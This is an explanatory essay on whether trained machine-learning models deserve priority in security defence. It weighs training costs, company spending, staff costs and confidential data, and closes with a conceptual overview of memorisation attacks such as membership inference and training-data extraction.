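# Why trained machine-learning models are attractive targets for attackers

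## What a trained model is and why someone would attack it

A machine-learning model is software that works from patterns in examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Banks use these models to flag stolen cards, hospitals use them to help read scans, and technology companies sell access to large language models, which write text and computer code on request. Each model relies on a set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. Someone who has the weights and knows the model's design can run the model.

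Security researchers have argued for about a decade that models attract attackers. A model can cost a great deal to build but very little to copy. It may reveal confidential records from its training data, and a business may depend on the decisions it makes. Some writers go further and call the model the most valuable part of the software system that contains it, which defenders ought to protect first. Judging that claim requires knowing how people build and run models, what else the system contains, and what "valuable" means.

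### From data to weights

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A weight is the strength of one connection. Training begins with random weights. For each example, the training code measures how far the network's output is from the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large language model trains on billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers.

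Developers of such models collect and clean text from across the internet, then pre-train the model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, usually specialised dataset. Smaller organisations often start with fine-tuning. A hospital can fine-tune a finished general model on its own X-rays, or train a small model from scratch on a single server.

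All this effort produces a file, or a handful of files, of numbers called weights, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). A few ordinary hard drives might hold even the largest models. The weights do nothing without a separate program to carry out the arithmetic, but the need for that program is a weak safeguard. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a paper on the licences that AI companies attach to their models, notes that weights usually come in a standard format and that anyone who has them can usually rewrite the program without much trouble.

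### From weights to users

Inference is running a trained model to get an answer. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and offer an application programming interface, or API, through which customers send queries and receive answers. A manufacturer can also ship the weights inside a camera, a car or a phone app. A customer may insist on running the model in an environment it controls or audits. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as common in finance, health care and government. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

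The API is the safest of these choices for keeping the weights secret, but it is still not very safe. OpenAI points out that a company selling a model's answers cannot keep the weights offline, as the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can with its keys. The decrypted weights have to be on machines that serve requests from the internet. Each new site that serves customers also gives attackers another place to steal them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics chips, notes that training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, whereas inference spreads over rented chips and shared data centres, with the same weights in place for millions of requests.

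### The rest of the system

ChatGPT is not a model. It is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A bank's fraud detector has less around it, but the same kinds of parts recur:

| Part | What it is | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | The program that sends inputs to the model and acts on the answers | Read what customers enter; change what happens after the model answers |
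| Training code | The methods and settings that turn data into weights | Build a similar model, given data and computing power |
| Datasets | The examples used in training and testing | Read the records directly; alter them so that the next model learns something false |
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Run the model without fees or supervision |
| Serving machines | The computers that hold the weights and run inference | Copy the weights, read queries, use the computing power, stop the service |
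| Credentials | The passwords and keys that open everything else | Whatever their rightful holder could do |

Cost is a poor measure of value for the last row, because a stolen password costs nothing to replace but may give an attacker access to everything in the other rows.

Other assets may be more important to protect than the trained model. *How Should you Protect your Machine Learning Models and IP?* (Warden, 2022) ranks training data first. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, lists data, model and training pipeline as the assets to protect and calls data the cornerstone. A RAND report on research know-how warns that stolen algorithmic insights could save a rival years of work. Such insights are found in code, documents and people's heads, and they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

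Which assets matter most also depends on who is ranking them. Zhou and colleagues divide the assets of a model sold as a service into six classes: the model itself, the application that a customer builds on it, users' data, training data, the model's behaviour, and resources such as computing time and billing. These belong to different parties. Zhou and colleagues call weights "the provider's most valuable assets", but a patient whose medical history passes through the service would rank the assets differently.

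### The argument and its history

Laid out as premises, the case for putting the model first runs like this:

1. *Cost.* Models are expensive to build.
2. *Records.* Models carry traces of the confidential data that went into them.
3. *Reliance.* Important decisions run through models.
4. *Copying.* Taking a model is easier than making one.
5. *Conclusion.* Therefore the model deserves priority in defence.

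Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that a competitive model requires expert labour, costly training and proprietary data, and that a thief can reproduce its functions without paying for any of these. They also warn that a model may retain pieces of medical or financial records.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because the premises describe only the model and the conclusion compares it with everything else. A customer database also takes years and money to assemble. It holds confidential records, the business stops without it, and a thief can copy it in an afternoon. Ranking the model above the database requires evidence that the model scores higher on these four points, or that the same sum spent on guarding it prevents more harm.

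Another problem with this argument is that high training costs and confidential training data tend to be found in different models. A frontier language model is very expensive to train, but much of its training data comes from public web pages. A hospital's small in-house model may be trained on many confidential records but cost very little to train.

Early papers made more modest claims. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gave three reasons an owner might want to keep a model confidential: sensitive training data, commercial value, and use in security work such as catching spam or fraud. It did not rank the model against other assets.

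O'Reilly's 2019 article *You created a machine learning application. Now make sure it’s secure* warned working programmers about tampering with training data, inputs that fool a model, and secrets that leak through a model's answers. It concerned projects "by which an organization lives or dies", and said that, compared with ordinary software, "the targets are more valuable". It gave no figures to support this, and did not compare a model's value with that of the database next to it. The article also expected organisations to run thousands of models, perhaps tens of thousands, generated and updated automatically by software, so it seems unlikely that each would be a company's most valuable asset. Its remedies began with an ordinary audit of what the assets are, where they are and who has access to them. It gave the example of Equifax, the credit bureau that was hacked because it had not installed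 its software updates.

Engineers at Microsoft gave a similar warning. They expected machine learning to become a more attractive target as people came to rely on it in health care, financial transactions, cars and home security, though they acknowledged that attacks on it were not yet common.

The strong version of the claim that trained models are worth stealing came with large language models. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, wrote that a thief who obtained the weights would have "the crown jewels of an AI organization's work". It argued that weights combine everything that is hard about building an advanced model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. Reproducing the weights requires all of these, but a thief needs only the model's design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model.

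RAND's second reason for concentrating on weights was that they are easier to guard than designs or training data. A design is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weights are bulky, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file. This is a sensible reason to spend money on guarding weights, but it concerns what defence can achieve and would hold even if the design were worth more than the weights. The study covered only theft from frontier developers. It set aside sabotage, service interruptions and the misuse of legitimate APIs, while acknowledging that they matter.

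Later writers have tended to repeat the phrase without its qualifications. According to *CloakLM*, the trained model "is the entire product" for many providers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give a more careful picture in *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field should do next. Hardware protection for weights, code and data while in use ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, the sharing of incident reports, and rules for what AI agents may do all ranked above both. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories, so the list is unlikely to understate the problem.

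### Three meanings of "valuable"

People often confuse three meanings of a model's value. The first is its replacement cost, or what it would take today to build another of equal performance. The second is the owner's loss if someone steals, corrupts or disables it. The third is the attacker's gain.

The cost of rebuilding a trained model, the cost to its owner of an attack and the price a thief could get for it can differ so much that none is a good guide to the others. Suppose a hospital has trained a small model to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month of discharge. (The figures here are invented.) An analyst could rebuild it in a week for $5,000, since the hospital still has the records. If an outsider shows that the model reveals which patients had psychiatric diagnoses, the hospital might spend $2 million on legal fees, dealings with regulators and letters to patients.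 A thief might get $200 for the model, because other hospitals treat different patients and can train their own.

The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* gives defenders the usual rule of ranking threats by likelihood multiplied by damage. The attacker's gain and the effort and danger of the attack affect the likelihood, while the damage is the owner's loss. The formula leaves out replacement cost, which is odd given how much of the argument depends on it.

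Someone who steals a model by copying its file leaves the original in place, so the owner does not have to build it again. The owner loses exclusive use of the model, which may be worth far more than the training cost or almost nothing, depending on what rivals already have. The owner would face the full replacement cost only if an attacker destroyed every copy, and a backup guards against that.

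Stealing a model saves the thief the cost of building it only if the thief would otherwise have built it. Most would have bought access or downloaded a free model. Tramèr and colleagues put avoiding query charges first among the motives for stealing a model through its API. They reported that Google's minimum price in 2016 was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, someone who planned 100,000 queries could save at most $50, however much the owner had spent on training. The other motives they list also have little to do with building costs. An attacker may want to learn about the people in the training data, or to study a spam or malware filter in order to evade it. An attacker trying to evade a filter has reason to study it however little it cost to build.

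### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers have long described what can go wrong with a system as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and these terms fit trained models fairly well. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read something. Integrity means only authorised people can create or change it. Availability means the system works when its users need it. Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers' goals in nearly the same way: learning private information such as training data, causing incorrect output, and disrupting timely and reliable access to the model.

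The cost premise concerns the confidentiality of the weights. The records premise concerns the confidentiality of the training data, which can leak through the model even when the dataset itself is secure. The reliance premise concerns integrity and availability, since a business that acts on a model's decisions suffers when those decisions are wrong or stop coming. The copying premise matters only for confidentiality. A fraudster who gets a bad payment past a bank's filter has not taken the model, so how easily it can be copied is irrelevant to that attack.

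The categories overlap. *Security and Privacy* gives the example of an image-sharing site with a model that removes violent pictures. The site keeps the model secret so that users cannot craft pictures that barely pass the filter, so confidentiality protects integrity. If attackers corrupt the training data until the model flags pictures at random, the service still runs, but the site has effectively lost its moderation.

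Researchers have studied these properties unevenly. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies of language-model services and found that 44.2% concentrated on whether the model behaves as its provider intends. Another 13.3% concentrated on availability, cost, accountability or whether customers get the model they pay for.

Open-weight models show why the distinctions matter. A bank that downloads one to screen loan applications loses money if an intruder alters its copy or takes it offline. RAND observes that there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it, which is right about secrecy but not about tampering or outages. And if the bank has fine-tuned the model on its customers' files, its version may contain secrets that the public one does not.

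## What it costs to build a model

The cost premise is the easiest of the four to check, because much of the cost of a large model is computing, which is priced by the hour. The estimate still depends on which expenses are counted. The computation that produced the weights may account for only a tenth of what a developer spent on computing for research, and neither figure includes the researchers' pay. A company that fine-tunes an existing model may spend less on computing than on the staff time spent approving the project.

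### The price of a training run

Training a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition. Engineers count these steps as floating-point operations (FLOP) and usually run them on graphics processing units (GPUs). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a short formula to convert a count of operations into dollars. Denain and Wu wrote the study for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the costs and inputs of AI development.

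> cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak is the speed a chip would reach if it never waited for anything. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, which is often low because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the part in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour.

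Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the figure Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800. At 30% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes about 47 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $94 million. On 20,000 chips, the run would last a little over three months.

Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Within those ranges, the cost of this run varies a good deal:

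| Utilisation | $1.50 an hour | $2.00 an hour | $3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $140 million | $187 million | $281 million |
| 30% | $70 million | $94 million | $140 million |
| 35% | $60 million | $80 million | $120 million |

The highest figure is nearly five times the lowest, for exactly the same model.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training code adjusts it according to its scores. This stage uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu put utilisation for this stage at 5% to 20% in their main text and at 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 5%, each operation costs six times what it does at 30%, so a developer that shifts work from pre-training to reinforcement learning can spend more without performing more operations. Training with less precise numbers lowers the cost. For a model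 trained with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, Denain and Wu raise the chip's peak to 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would cut the cost in the example to about $61 million.

Two dollars an hour is a rental price. A developer that owns its chips pays less per hour, but has to buy them first. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, priced ownership by depreciation. They assumed that progress in hardware cuts the value of existing chips by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%, and charged each run for the value its chips lost in the meantime:

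> cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Assuming each chip costs $30,000, including its share of the server and network, an hour of use costs about $1.10 and the run in the example costs about $52 million, plus electricity. That is a little over half the rental figure. Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, where estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average.

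The 20,000 chips would cost $600 million to buy. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to acquire, but that the final training run used up only $40 million in hardware value and energy. A newcomer would need to raise the full $800 million before starting, although the run itself cost closer to $40 million because the chips were still there afterwards. Entry has since become more expensive, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

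Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

### Everything before the final run

The formula gives only the cost of the final training run. Before that run, a developer experiments at smaller scales, generates synthetic data, tries ideas that fail and trains models it never releases. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing between these activities and final runs. But MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared the two companies with OpenAI, using Epoch AI's existing estimate for 2024.

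The two Chinese companies did not say what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They took the number of operations used to train each released model from Epoch AI's database and applied the formula. They matched each period's spending to models that came out one quarter later, reasoning that a company pays for research some months before releasing the result. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, the hourly price and any operation counts that developers had not adequately disclosed. Each repetition used the same hourly price for every model, so an error in the price would shift all the estimates in the same direction instead of averaging out.

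Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing, 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

Denain and Wu acknowledge wide error bars on all three shares. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 video model alone accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute, and the 90% interval for the model's cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they could remove Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments that led to them. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its research figure covers only compute bought from other companies. Still, OpenAI's final runs would need to have cost about five times the estimate to make up even half of its research compute.

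These shares imply that companies spend roughly four to ten times as much on research computing as on final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, based on evidence about GPT-3 and other models of that period. Developers may experiment more than they used to, but the two figures also measure different things. Cottier and colleagues were estimating the computing used to develop one model, whereas a company's annual research bill includes work on models it will release later or never release.

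This weakens the link between high spending and the value of the weights. If about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing went on something other than final runs, much of the money bought knowledge of what works. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learned it could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. The weights are still worth guarding, because a thief who has them can run the model without that knowledge. But the multi-billion-dollar figures are mostly the cost of research, so a defender who takes them seriously should worry about the research too.

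If knowledge spreads this way, companies that trail the frontier should need fewer experiments and devote a larger share of their computing to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

### What the accounts show

Epoch AI has also broken down total spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. The figures are in millions of dollars, and the periods differ:

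| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Research computing was the largest item at all three companies, at 42% of spending for Anthropic, 45% for MiniMax and 59% for Z.ai. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from the companies' published accounts. However, the $142 million here for nine months of research computing at MiniMax is slightly more than the $141 million that Denain and Wu give for twelve, so either the two figures use different definitions or one is wrong. The Anthropic column is less reliable because it comes from press reports of a year-end projection that the company itself considered optimistic.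 Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from a reported profit margin, put the remainder under staff and other costs, and describes the result as somewhat speculative.

Anthropic has since published its own accounts, first in a prospectus for its stock-market flotation, filed on 26 October 2026, and then in third-quarter results added on 2 November. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter and $18.808 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It spent $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for that year if it spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that computing costs were 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the previous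 quarter.

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, November 2026). Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. OpenAI started from a higher base and has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

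These sums include the computing that answers customers' questions, so they overstate the cost of building Claude. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put inference at about 40% of Anthropic's computing budget. If the same split held in 2026, and if Anthropic used between 9.6% and 22.6% of its research computing for final runs, as the other three companies did, then all its final runs in the first nine months of the year cost between $1 billion and $2.6 billion. This estimate is crude, because nobody outside Anthropic knows either share, but it suggests that producing the weights accounts for perhaps a tenth of the total.

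The cost of computing also depends on the length of the contract. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable computing on multi-year contracts. Someone who had to rebuild a model quickly would probably pay the short-term price.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing, the largest number in the prospectus. This figure is even less relevant because it is a promise to pay for future work, not part of the cost of any model that a thief could copy today.

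### What the people cost

Staff costs are harder to estimate than chip costs, because staff work on several models at once and companies pay them partly in shares. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They started from each developer's list of contributors, which had 25 names for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of a full-time job on the model. They valued a year of full-time work at about $330,000, including shares.

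On those assumptions, researchers, engineers and their managers accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model, or about a fifth to a third if their pay is counted without company shares. The 49% was for Gemini Ultra. Cottier and colleagues thought that figure was unusually high because Google makes its own chips cheaply and had listed so many contributors. They warned against applying the percentages to later models.

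Staff costs make up a somewhat smaller share in more recent accounts. By Epoch AI's figures, staff accounted for 25% of combined spending on staff and research computing at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Those figures cover all employees, including any who sell the product, so the share for model developers must be lower. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, about 15% of its combined spending on staff and computing, though that computing includes inference.

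Anthropic's staff costs have shrunk relative to its revenue, but each employee is extremely expensive. Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese report on the amended prospectus, notes that personnel cost more than twice the company's revenue in 2023 and only 15% of it in the first nine months of 2026. The workforce grew fivefold over roughly the last two years of that period. It reached about 5,300 by the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives the average cost per worker as $107,000 a month, or about $1.3 million a year, which is nearly four times what Cottier and colleagues assumed for model developers two years earlier.

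Most of this is stock-based pay, which Dina puts at $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.711 billion. That leaves about $38,000 per worker per month for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. A company that pays in shares hands over no cash when it grants them. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because they then own a smaller part of the company. Accountants generally value the shares at the date of the grant and spread the expense over the years in which the employee earns them. Anthropic's personnel expense fell from $1.857 billion to $1.711 billion between the second and third quarters because some option awards had fully vested, although replacing its employees had not become any cheaper.

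Recording employees' shares at their value when granted also understates what a competitor would have to pay to hire the same people. An engineer whose shares have risen tenfold since the grant will want compensation for their present value, so an estimate of the cost of replacing the team should use that value.

Individual offers can be far above the average. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was talking about a competitor, and Meta disputed his description. But if even one offer was that large, Meta was willing to pay more for one person than the $94 million cost of the training run in the worked example. The money would have been for that person's knowledge and future work, which a weights file doesn't contain.

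Staff and computing costs are also becoming harder to separate, because models now do some of the research. Anthropic told investors that the monthly value of its own use of Claude, at list prices, passed its monthly personnel expense excluding stock in April 2026. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cautions that this value is notional, since Anthropic does not charge itself retail prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, was recently doubling about every month. As this continues, companies will record more of the cost of thinking up and testing ideas as computing, so a falling staff share would be poor evidence that ideas matter less.

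### A company's own model

Very few organisations pay for anything like this, and fine-tuning an existing model can take little computing. A common rule of thumb is that training requires about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or a piece of one). Suppose an insurer wants to fine-tune an open-weight model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 claim files of about 5,000 tokens each. One pass through the files takes 6 × 8 billion × 50 million, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 30% utilisation, that is a little over two GPU-hours, which cost about $4.50, so even a hundred failed attempts would cost less than $500.

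The insurer also needs a correct decision for each file, with reasons, for the model to learn from. If a claims specialist takes ten minutes over each file and costs $80 an hour (both figures are invented), these decisions cost about $133,000, roughly 30,000 times the cost of a single training pass. Having two specialists review each file and discuss their disagreements more than doubles the cost. Someone must then test the model on claims it has not seen, check that it treats customers lawfully and connect it to the claims system.

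A small predictive model, such as one that scores card payments for fraud, may train on an ordinary server in an afternoon. Its labels may also cost very little, because customers report fraudulent payments unprompted. Labels cost more for a model that finds tumours on scans, because a radiologist has to mark the tumours by hand unless the hospital can take the answers from its existing records. The cost of building a small model therefore depends more on whether the organisation's normal work already records the right answers than on the model's size.

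An insurer that lost its model's weights but kept its labelled files could retrain the model for a few dollars. An outsider without those files would first need to collect claims and hire specialists. Most of the investment is in the labelled dataset, which fits Warden's advice to protect training data ahead of the model.

### Money spent, replacement cost and expected income

People who say that a model "cost $5 billion" usually mean the money its developer has already spent, including failed experiments and chips at last year's prices. Replacement cost is more useful for deciding how much to spend on guarding the model. The money already spent should not determine that amount, because better security cannot recover it.

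The cost of replacing a model depends on who replaces it. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including roughly $500 million on final training runs. If it had lost every copy of the resulting weights but kept its code, data and notes, it could have repeated those runs for about $500 million, plus the income it lost in the meantime. A competitor with none of that knowledge would also have had to repeat some of the other research and hire people capable of doing it. Both costs fall as chips and methods improve, so replacing an old model may cost far less than its developer paid.

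A model can also be worth more or less than it would cost to replace. Its value by expected income is the extra money that its owner expects to earn from having it, compared with the best alternative, with later years discounted because money later is worth less than money now:

> value = sum over each year t of (income with the model − income with the best alternative) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here r is the annual discount rate. Suppose the $94 million model from the worked example will bring in $60 million more than its predecessor would have in its first year and $20 million more in its second, before a successor replaces it. These figures are also invented. At a 10% discount rate, the model is worth about $71 million, less than the cost of the final run. If a rival gives away an equally good model after the first year, the second year's advantage disappears and the value drops to about $55 million.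 By contrast, if the insurer's model saves $500,000 a year for three years compared with the next best method, it is worth about $1.2 million, or roughly nine times the cost of the labels.

A model's value to its owner depends on what the owner could use instead. A bank's model may prevent $50 million of fraud a year, but if the bank could license a product that prevents $48 million, having its own model is worth $2 million a year, less the difference in running costs. Owners who credit their model with the full $50 million will greatly overestimate its value.

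Company accounts do not report any of these values for a particular model, and they can mislead a hasty reader. Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says*, reports that most of it was an accounting charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company's shares had risen, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Little of the loss was therefore money spent on building models. Over the same six months, the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out.

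### Why market value is not model value

Some arguments for guarding weights start from what investors think a company is worth. In June, Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data firm PitchBook, what the prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion. By early November, Kabir was writing about a potential $1.5 trillion flotation. The difference of more than $500 billion is over 25 times what Anthropic spent on all its computing in the first nine months of 2026. No plausible change in the cost of building its models could account for a difference that large, which arose because investors had changed their minds about the company's future.

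Part of Anthropic's valuation comes from assets that a thief could not get by copying all its model weights. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, which would make it valuable even if its product were terrible. Investors also pay for its customers, its staff and its contracts for scarce chips.

Much of the rest depends on models that do not exist yet. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic is betting its business on AI that helps build its successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The current model helps with that work and brings in the revenue that pays for it, but may not do so for long.

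A share price is also the price of a small claim on a company's profits, not of control over its assets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits, and is held by a company that the co-founders organised. Buyers of ordinary shares are paying for future income and have little say over what happens to the weights. The price of their shares multiplied by the number of shares is therefore not a price at which anyone could buy the model.

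A defender would benefit from knowing how far the company's value would fall if someone stole or published the weights. That fall would depend on investors' estimates of how many customers would leave, how quickly a successor could replace the stolen model and how much a thief could do with it in the meantime. A defender can't infer those estimates from the share price before a theft.

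## Confidential training data and how much of it a model reveals

Like an insurer with its claim files, many banks and hospitals that build their own models probably spend most of their modeling budget on data that nobody else can buy. A thief can break into the database or try to recover the data from the model. Recovery can work very well or hardly at all, depending largely on how much data the model was trained on and how often each record appeared in it.

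### Why the data is scarce

Hospitals hold far more patient records than they may share. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing health data unless an exception applies, and American law limits what hospitals can disclose. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) note in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* that limits on access to health records hold back both medical research and model development.

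Payment records are scarce simply because few companies see them. Mastercard trained a model on its own transactions. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT*, the model beat standard industry techniques at recognising unusual but legitimate purchases.

Legal protection also affects who would want a stolen copy of the data. A hospital group that trained a model on a rival's stolen records would be breaking the law and would have trouble explaining where the data came from, but neither problem would deter a blackmailer. Confidential records may therefore be worth less to competitors than the cost of collecting them suggests, and more to criminals.

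Even public documents may become scarce data once an expert has judged them. Bridgewater, an American investment firm, trained a model in 2026 to help decide which financial documents its investors should read. Thinking Machines, whose training service Bridgewater used, published the paper on the model, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. The paper covers six tasks, such as judging whether a news article matters to a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins.

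Leading commercial models averaged about 50% accuracy on these tasks when Bridgewater gave them only a description of each one. With instructions from Bridgewater's experts, the best of them reached 78.2%. Bridgewater then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which reached 84.7%. It made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best commercial model and cost less than a tenth as much per task.

Getting accurate labels was the hard part. Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors who used non-experts, and models trained on them did badly because many of the labels were wrong. Having its own investors label everything would have been too expensive. So the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels, looked for documents where the model's output still differed from the label it was trained on, and sent only those to the investors. Bridgewater's edition of *Learning to Replicate Expert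 Judgment in Financial Tasks* credits the result to "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text".

### Is the dataset worth more than the model?

Warden, who had spent a decade helping companies release machine-learning products, advised them to treat training data like source code and model files like compiled programs. He wrote that a stolen model file was usually of little use. He thought he could copy most products faster with only the dataset than with all the training and deployment code but no data.

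Warden had several reasons for thinking that a copied model file has little value to a competitor. The competitor's hardware and customers are usually different, so it would need to change the model, and a finished model is hard to change. The model also needs updating as the world changes, which is difficult for someone who has only the file. Copying the file infringes copyright, and an owner can make the copying easy to prove by training the model to give an odd response, such as labelling one company's logo "Duck". Warden thought most copycats would do better to start from a free public model.

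Bridgewater's experience partly supports this. Its base model is free to download and its training method is now public, so the investors' labels are the main thing a rival still lacks. Before Bridgewater published the method, however, a thief who stole only the labels might well have ended up with a model not worth using. A standard training method reached only 73.5%, worse than the best commercial model with a good prompt, and removing any one of the final method's three main improvements lowered the score by 10 to 12.5 percentage points.

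The model file would also have been more useful to a thief than Warden's comparison suggests. Another investor with similar interests could have run it the same day. The thief could also have used it to label thousands of new documents with about 85% accuracy, then trained a new model on those labels. It is less clear how long the file would stay useful. PYMNTS notes that the researchers left open whether the model's accuracy would last as company filings and central banks' language change. If its accuracy fades quickly, the investors who can make new labels are worth more than the old labels or the model.

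Warden worked mostly with small models that run on phones and other devices and are cheap to train. His ranking is almost certainly right for a hospital's small classifier. It fails for a frontier language model, because someone who stole the training data for the $94 million model in the earlier example would still have to pay for the training run.

Apart from cost, another reason to guard a confidential dataset ahead of the model is that the dataset contains every record in readable form. A model trained on it usually reveals a small part of the data at most, and only to someone who works to extract it.

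### How a model gives records away

A model tends to be slightly more confident about an example it was trained on than about a similar new one. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, define memorisation as the change in a model's prediction on a record caused by including that record in the training data. Researchers measure it by training many models, some with the record and some without, and comparing their predictions.

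An attacker can exploit memorisation in several ways, which require different starting knowledge:

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A whole record, or most of one | Whether the record was in the training data |
| Attribute reconstruction | Part of a record | A likely value for a missing part |
| Verbatim extraction | A prompt, often the opening words of a text | Passages of the training data |

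The strongest membership attacks compare two explanations of the model's behaviour. The attacker trains reference models, some with the record and some without, and notes how confident each kind is about it. The attacker then computes

> ratio = Pr(target model's confidence, if the record was in) ÷ Pr(target model's confidence, if it was out)

and guesses that the record was in the training data if the ratio is high. This takes many reference models, so it is expensive against a large language model and cheap against a small one.

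For extraction, the relevant number is the probability that a language model will produce a passage word for word. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

> Pr(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

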